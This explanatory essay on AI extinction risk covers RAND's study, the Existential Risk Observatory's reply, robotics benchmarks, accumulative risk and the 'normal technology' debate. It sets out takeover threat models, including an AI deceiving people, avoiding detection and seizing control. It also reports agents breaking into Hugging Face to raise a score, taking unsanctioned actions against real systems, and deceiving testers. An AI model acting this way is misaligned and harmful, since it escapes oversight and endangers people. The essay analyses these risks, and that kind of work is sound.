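Many steps separate a computer break-in from human extinction, and few people have tried to work them out. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, is one of the most careful attempts. Vermeer, who led the work, described it for general readers in "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" in *Scientific American*.

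The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, reasoning that humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

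Researchers have considered three ways in which AI might bring about a nuclear war. Governments might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The researchers could not find a plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they judged that some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter that might follow. The warheads could not contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

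Disease worried them more. The number of survivors depends on how many people a disease reaches as well as how many of those it kills:

survivors = N × (1 − r × d)

where N is the world's population, r the share of people the disease reaches and d the share of those who die. If it reached all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, about 820,000 would be left. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If the disease killed everyone it reached but missed one person in a hundred, 82 million would be left. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to miss or spare fewer than one person in two million.

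Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help them spread fast. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. The report concludes more cautiously that the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely but could not rule it out (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

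Global warming was the clearest challenge to the researchers' hypothesis. They did not think carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave people nowhere to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

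Hiding such an industry would be extremely hard. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Making 300 million tonnes, even over 30 years, would require producing 10 million tonnes a year, several hundred times as much. Emissions on that scale would also cause detectable warming long before they killed everyone, unless most of the gas was released at once.

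RAND's hypothesis therefore held for nuclear weapons, was undecided for disease, and looked doubtful for greenhouse gases. Vermeer says that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but is not completely out of the question. Treating the three methods separately may make humanity look safer than it is. RAND acknowledges that a disease would not need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear attacks on the survivors followed, and that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

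Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

They argue that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits highly and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research, all of which would be useful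 even if he were wrong about AI.

The first item on the list, an objective of causing extinction, is open to dispute, because the paperclip maker destroys humanity only as a side effect of making paperclips. RAND's three methods do seem to require intent, since someone would have to pursue the last survivors or make vast quantities of gas in secret. But they do not cover the scenario that worries ÓhÉigeartaigh, in which an AGI remakes the environment without regard for human survival.

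### Whether machines could manage without people

The last item on RAND's list is easier to test. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the RAND team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died. An AI would need robots to do its maintainers' work if it were to outlast them.

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a humanoid robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, for a total of 100 scored attempts per model.

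Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the nine models tested, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine earned full marks for walking around a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but handling objects was much harder. No model put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they managed to put a box on a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

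The models also had help from a separate controller that kept the robot balanced. Anthropic had found in July that language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

Long jobs are harder still. Another test released that month, Robots' Last Exam, set nine models 16 complete workflows in simulated places such as cafés and laboratories. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, none of them finished a single workflow with a realistic robot body. On short, separate tasks the best model completed 46 of 80, or 57.5 per cent. If a job consisted of five such tasks in a row, and success at each were independent, the chance of finishing it would be

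0.575⁵ ≈ 0.06

or 6 per cent. Keeping a power station running takes thousands of steps, and some mistakes would damage the station.

Machines in 2026 cannot maintain themselves, but the obstacles are shrinking quickly. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how the first Astra model surprised roboticists in September by controlling real robot arms directly, although it had to pause for seconds to think between movements. Part of that delay comes from how the model is connected to the robot. When Robocurve changed only the control software, Astra's median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and its success rate rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten.

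Robots are also getting cheaper. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to about 23,000 dollars. It also quotes the co-founder of a robotics laboratory, who expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He has an interest in saying so, and assembling a robot from finished parts is much easier than making the motors and chips. The article also points out that doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

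### The reply that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods, and that people cannot predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. This objection somewhat weakens any claim that extinction is impossible, but it cannot show that a further method exists. A reader who commented on the reply complained that it gave no concrete example of one.

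Its main argument is that an AI could take control first and cause human extinction later. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI might likewise take control by showing enough strength, or by manipulating what people believe and hiring them to do what it needed. Once securely in control, it could bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time.

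If this is right, it weakens most of RAND's four requirements. An AI already in control would not need to hide. It could keep human maintainers working until robots could replace them, and it could use their factories to build the robots. Isolated communities would be less of an obstacle because the AI would have no deadline for reaching them. The occupation of the Netherlands shows what control makes possible. In the years after the surrender, the occupiers and their collaborators sent about three-quarters of the country's Jews to their deaths.

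But the occupation ended after five years, because Germany had not defeated all the armies outside the Netherlands. The Observatory's argument requires permanent control of the whole world, and one small country's surrender is poor evidence for that. The example also doesn't explain how a program would acquire the kind of force that made the Dutch surrender. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

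Another commenter accused the Observatory of unfairly changing the criteria, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. The complaint is accurate but a weak defense of RAND's study, because counting only extinction leaves out cases where people survive but permanently lose control.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

RAND and the Observatory both imagine an AI that sets out to defeat humanity. A catastrophe might also build up from many smaller, unplanned harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the sudden kind "decisive" and the gradual kind "accumulative". In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, lesser disruptions slowly weaken the systems a society relies on, until a shock it could once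 have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

People usually classify the lesser disruptions as social or ethical problems rather than existential ones. Kasirzadeh's examples include false information, manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Each might be manageable alone, but they could make one another worse. For instance, a population that no longer trusted its news or its government would be harder to organise after a cyberattack on its banks. Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people might come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, making them less able to recover if it failed.

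The argument depends on whether societies repair the damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose that a society can survive any shock smaller than R, that R starts at 100, and that disruptions take away 5 points a year while repairs restore 4. After t years

R = 100 − (5 − 4) × t

so after 60 years R is 40, and a shock of 50 that the society would once have survived brings it down. If repairs restored 5 points a year instead, R would stay at 100 and the same disruptions would never add up to anything. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure R for a real society. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

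Many societies have recovered from wars and economic collapse. To be existential, an accumulating catastrophe would have to overwhelm this ability to recover nearly everywhere and leave the survivors unable to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each of these steps, because severe disruption does not by itself imply extinction or permanent collapse. They apply the same standard to a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines, which would be existential only if people lost every realistic way of taking the decisions back.

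Trial and error is more likely to work against a gradual catastrophe than a sudden one, but people would have to recognise the pattern. Lost jobs, distrust of institutions and failing public services all have other causes too, so people could argue for decades about how much of the damage came from AI.

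## Why the generality of a system matters

People have used electronic computers since the 1940s, and billions are now in use. Faulty software has killed people in hospitals and aircraft, but it has never come close to ending humanity. Anyone who thinks a future program could do so has to explain how it would differ from ordinary programs, and the usual answer is that it would be both general and much more capable.

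When the chess computer Deep Blue was in a bad position, it could only look for a better move. It could not unsettle Kasparov with a remark or tamper with his clock, because its calculations covered only the board. A general system can try other methods when its first ones fail. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face to get a better score.

### What designers can foresee

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compare a general AI with a nuclear reactor. The reactor's designers anticipate events such as a valve sticking or the core overheating, and make sure that none becomes a catastrophe. A toaster's designers similarly plan for bread but not for cloth, so cloth in a toaster may catch fire. Safety of this kind depends on knowing what situations will arise.

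Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. There are far too many chess positions to store a good move for each, and a program that merely repeated the programmers' own choices would not have beaten a world champion. They could still be confident that Deep Blue would try to win and would do nothing except play chess.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre separates three things that a designer might want to predict: a system's results, its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its scope (the fields in which it works). He explains that only the results are unpredictable in a narrow program, but all three can be in a general-purpose system. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Text contains the products of many kinds of work,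 so a model that predicts it well has to learn something about each.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who does not know whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises it is very safe. They suspect that no other kind of guarantee is possible for a general AI. Its designers could not check what it would do in every setting, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do.

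### The argument in four steps

1. A general system can work in any field that people can, including the invention of new technologies.
2. Nobody can list all its dangers in advance, because some of them would come from technologies that do not yet exist.
3. A safeguard against one danger gives little protection against the others.
4. A general system that was also very capable could therefore cause a catastrophe for which nobody had prepared.

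Some invented numbers show why the length of the list matters. Suppose that every danger has its own safeguard, and that each safeguard has a 99 per cent chance of holding. A program with one dangerous use is then 99 per cent safe. If a general system has 100 such uses, and the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. This is generous to the general system, because it leaves out the dangers that nobody listed. It also assumes that safeguards fail at random, whereas a system looking for a way past them would concentrate on the weakest.

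The third step is the most doubtful, because some safeguards work without anyone knowing what the danger is. Cutting off a system's internet access, limiting its spending or requiring a person to approve each action would obstruct an unforeseen plan as well as a familiar one. But these measures also make the system less useful, and they can fail. The sandboxes around OpenAI's agents were one such safeguard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

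Generality alone does not make a system dangerous. People are general in this sense, and societies live with eight billion of them without listing what each might do. This works partly because people have roughly similar abilities and can monitor one another. The first version of ChatGPT was general too, but not capable enough to do much damage. Aguirre therefore places the danger in systems that combine high generality, intelligence and autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the ability to work across fields as one property among several, along with speed, access to tools and wide deployment. They reject the inference that a more capable AI must be more dangerous.

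### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, put forward much of this argument before most people had seen a computer. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled those problems.

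Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how it might happen. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as intelligent as a human baby would cost many times more, but one as intelligent as a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen by 1978.

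*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". This conclusion depends on generality, because a machine that was brilliant at everything except designing machines would not start the process.

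Writers often end the quotation there, as Gizmodo does, but Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he first used the argument as a reason to build it soon.

Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence would differ from other technologies because it would speed up progress in every other field. It would probably soon develop any technology that people can now foresee, and many others "of which we are as yet clueless". The foreseeable ones included cures for ageing and disease, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help prevent other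 existential disasters.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares oppose building a general system at all. They agree with Good and Bostrom about how much such a system could do, but they do not expect anyone to be able to control it. A general system could produce both weapons and cures, so its generality alone is not enough to decide whether to build it.

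Yudkowsky and Soares measure a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it already knows. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book, illustrates this by comparing humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but neither can do what the other does. Humans have learned to fly faster and dive deeper than both in vehicles they designed, though their ancestors never needed to do either.

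Yudkowsky and Soares argue that generality comes in degrees. AlphaGo, which came after Deep Blue, beat the best human Go players, and a variant of its method then broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games, but it still could not go to a shop and buy milk. They concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. This is a serious gap in the argument because, without a way to measure generality, nobody can say how general a system has to be before its dangers become too varied to list.

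### Cleverer people would raise the same concern

Some people hope to keep up with AI by improving human brains through genetic engineering or electronic implants. Nielsen thinks this would probably increase the danger, since cleverer people would be better at finding recipes for ruin. He accepts the objection that his real concern is scientific ingenuity in destructive hands rather than AI itself. Good similarly expected in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, specially bred men and women would bring about the same explosive progress.

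But computers would greatly increase how many such minds could exist and how fast they could think. A bred genius would need about twenty years to grow up, and nobody could copy her. Bostrom pointed out that copying an artificial mind would cost almost nothing once the hardware existed. Nielsen imagines a million such minds, each running a thousand times faster than the original. In one year they would do as much thinking as the original could in a billion years, though much of it might be repetition.

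### Whether any mind is really general

Some critics reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is not good at chess compared with a computer, and he seems good only because other people are so much worse.

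Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method does better than any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. This rules out a system that excels at everything, but most possible problems contain no pattern to learn. Chemistry, engineering and politics do contain patterns, so a system could be good at all of them without being good at everything.

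The argument about danger does not require a system to have universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who are right that human intelligence has narrow limits, would replace the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and to do things that humans cannot. Such a system could presumably learn to invent weapons, so the four steps would apply to it too.

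They have a stronger point about cost. A system that concentrates its resources on one task can usually do that task better than a system that spreads them over many. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with three imaginary minds that take equal effort to build. Each has a score for three kinds of intelligence, and its power is the product of the three:

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

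20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000

100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500

In this example, the most lopsided general mind is the most powerful, but a truly narrow one gains no advantage. A chess program would score zero in two of the three areas, so the product of its scores would be zero however well it played.

### Dangerous tools and limited services

A narrow tool can still be dangerous if its one field is dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed a drug-design program that normally avoided toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Finding submarines, the advance behind Bostrom's "safe first strike", is another narrow task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report fears that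 advanced AI could locate both submarines and mobile missile launchers, but note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat even a superintelligence at this.

So a system does not have to be general to cause serious harm. But people know what a program that designs molecules might do, and they can control the chemicals that its most harmful designs would require. Someone would also have to choose a molecule, make it and release it. A general system might help with all of those steps, and with another plan if the first failed.

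Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, sees some value in making an AI narrow. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers growing an AI that learns only medical ideas and facts, which might be useful in research but too weak and narrow to do harm. According to the note, this project has a slim chance of being "merely extremely dangerous" instead of almost certainly fatal.

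The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed another way to avoid a general machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many services, each doing a bounded job, could together provide broad ability without any single agent pursuing its own aims. One service might design proteins, another might check the designs, and others might develop new services when people needed them.

A collection of services that can produce any new service is general as a whole, so nobody could list all its dangers either. Drexler's proposal still has an advantage, because people could inspect what passed between the services and decide what to do with it. Aguirre wants much the same from what he calls Tool AI. He writes on the website Keep The Future Human that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, since we already have human ones who could use better tools. He would make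 developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly general, intelligent and autonomous, and shield the makers of more limited systems from that liability.

The weakness of both proposals is that they conflict with companies' commercial incentives. Requiring a person to approve every step slows the work down, so companies have a reason to drop the requirement. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build a system general enough to do anything a human can.

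### Whether general intelligence endangers its owners

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence endangers any species that has it. He calls it a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner gain other abilities, which can include the ability to destroy itself. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already face existential risks of their own making. Horseshoe crabs and their close relatives have lasted for more than 450 million years with nothing like general intelligence. Klotz concludes that even an AGI that did exactly what its makers wanted would carry the same danger.

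Klotz's evolutionary evidence is weak. He compares a single species, humans, with long lines of related species, and our short record shows only that we are young. He also chooses lineages that survived, although the great majority of species without general intelligence have died out. He believes that no other survival strategy threatens its own species, but some geologists think that cyanobacteria, one of his examples of success, released so much oxygen that they set off a worldwide ice age. Intelligence also offers protection that crabs lack, such as a chance of deflecting an asteroid. The evolutionary comparison adds little to Klotz's claim that obedience would not make an AGI safe, though he may still be right because of what people could ask it to invent.

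### How rules use the distinction

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gave general-purpose models their own legal category. Schwab and colleagues quote the Act as covering a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers fix a model's capabilities when they train it, and every product built on the model inherits them, so an inspector who examined only one product could miss most of what the model can do.

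The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including tests, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below the line. If all eight billion people did one calculation every five seconds, they would do 1.6 billion a second and would need

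10²⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ seconds

or about 200 million years. Aguirre cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the line is not a high one by current standards. California's law on frontier models uses a line ten times higher.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how general or dangerous it is. Broad training takes a lot of computation, but better methods let developers reach the same ability with less. A narrow biological model can also be worrying when trained with far fewer operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this by setting a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

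Some developers instead set thresholds based on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits to safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and while it is still developing a "Critical" one. These thresholds measure dangerous abilities more directly than a count of operations does, but they still cover only known dangers. The self-improvement category partly makes up for this, since a system that could greatly improve itself might acquire abilities that nobody had listed.

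Few governments regulate general-purpose models directly. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, counting the European Union as one. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do, so most of the prohibitions can be enforced only after someone has misused a system.

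## How far capability turns into power

A system that can design a weapon still needs someone to build the weapon, and a system that could run a company needs someone to put it in charge. People who fear superintelligence think enough capability would overcome obstacles like these. Their best-known comparison is to what human intelligence has done to other animals. Regulators who set capability thresholds also assume that a more capable system is more dangerous.

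### The gorilla comparison

A gorilla is several times stronger than a person, but gorillas' survival now depends almost entirely on what people do. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the more intelligent descendants ended up in control of the stronger ones. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep control of their own future after creating machines much more intelligent than themselves.

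Greater intelligence would not be a threat on its own, so the argument also needs the premise that the machine's aims may differ from ours. To get timber, minerals and farmland, people clear the forests where gorillas live, though few want gorillas to die out. Gorillas have done better where people decided to protect them. Mountain gorillas numbered only a few hundred in the 1980s and now number more than 1,000.

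MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. As evidence for the first claim, it cites the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This shows that the best human performance need not be a limit, but it is not evidence about a superintelligence's goals, since a Go program tries to win only because its designers trained it to.

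The gorilla comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future to a physically weaker one, even without war or ill will. It is much less useful as a forecast. Humans have had much the same brains throughout their history, but for most of that time they did not threaten gorillas as a species. Farming, firearms and a human population of billions endangered gorillas, and all three took a long time to develop. A machine trained on human writing would start with much of our accumulated knowledge, but without our farms, factories and armies.

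Gorillas also had no part in designing early humans, testing them, deciding which ones to keep or controlling their food supply. AI developers do the equivalent of all four with their systems, which should make it harder for a cleverer machine to take over, at least while developers use those advantages.

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to rank minds by intelligence. On his website, The Technium, Kevin Kelly points out that nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, because researchers have many measures for different kinds of thinking but none that covers them all. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people, replies in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by citing a tongue-in-cheek paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine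 can be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is.

Alexander is right about extreme cases, and the gorilla comparison depends only on those. Kelly's objection does count against precise-sounding multiples, which nobody has a scale to measure. For example, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned in November 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

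### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The most influential objection to the gorilla comparison is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they expect it to change society through the same slow process as earlier inventions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

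They would stop talking about intelligence and talk about power instead. They set out the fear of superintelligence as a chain:

rising capability → growing power → loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence assume that a very capable system will become powerful whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can limit how much power AI systems get, even as their capabilities rise.

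Narayanan and Kapoor give three main reasons for this. The first is that human ability includes what our tools let us do. Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but technology lets them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they write, we are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. Because AI is another tool, they compare an AI system with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the system alone would be more intelligent.

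*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this claim is true by definition, because any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people using it. The history of chess also casts doubt on the claim. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted contests in which a human and a computer played as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the best computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

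Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the chess example to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. But a person who accepts every move the computer suggests makes a team as strong as the computer without being in control of the game. So even if people with AI could always match AI alone, the people might not be making the decisions.

The second reason is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it. In a follow-up on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system cannot overcome these limits by improving its own design. No matter how well a program rewrites its own code, it does not gain the legal right to sign a contract or the results of a five-year drug trial. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes a similar point with chess. An ordinary player with a full set of pieces could easily beat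 a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns.

Unlike a chess player, who cannot add pieces to the board, an AI agent might be able to earn, borrow or steal more money and computers. Laws, passwords and budgets restrain a system only as long as people keep enforcing them and the system cannot get round them. A system that could fool or persuade the people enforcing them would face much weaker limits.

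The third reason is that companies and governments can control how they deploy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because busy people would approve everything without looking. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- audits before and during use
- monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit
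- "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires
- designs that let people reverse what a system has done

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail early. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important, so Bostrom's paperclip maker could never get the power it needs. Early failures would expose a system that misunderstands its instructions, but not one that understands the tests and behaves well until it has passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception. They call it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

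Alexander agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, partly because they buy time. He doubts they would hold against much more capable AI. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security, and they still investigate whether their own staff are loyal.

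In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test, before any customer or regulator had a decision to make. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They could reply that stricter use of the methods they recommend, such as least privilege, might have prevented the break-in. Even so, developers would need to apply those controls from the start of testing.

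### Predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both abilities matter for power, since a system that could foresee its opponents' decisions and persuade people to help it would need much less strength of its own. Persuasion is also one of the four things RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction.

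They reasoned that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about elections, which depend partly on chance and on facts that nobody has. They thought the best human forecasters were already close to the lowest error possible.

Alexander accepted that such limits exist but saw no reason to place them at the human level. He compared Narayanan and Kapoor's view to concluding that the speed of light must be 25 miles an hour because the fastest human runs at that speed. He also pointed out that the best forecasters keep being overtaken. In 1980, people might have thought professional pundits were at the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually good records, and teams of them did better still.

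Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misread them, because they count training, data and tools as part of human ability and expect that ability to improve. Better polls, for instance, would lower the irreducible error for everyone. They had claimed that forecasting takes fairly little calculation, so a computer's speed would not give it the decisive advantage it has in chess.

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single question is

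(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

At first, the prediction seemed likely to hold. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, and by a wider margin in the last contest than in the first. Early in 2026, superforecasters still led a test called ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* calculated that this lead was equal to about a year of AI progress, since the best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the previous year. It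 expected AI to match superforecasters in November.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, though the results were more consistent with equality than with an AI lead. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

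Some comparisons between AI and human forecasters are imperfect. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the two groups did not face the same questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI firm, likewise describes the recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also reports that experts still rate AI below the top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

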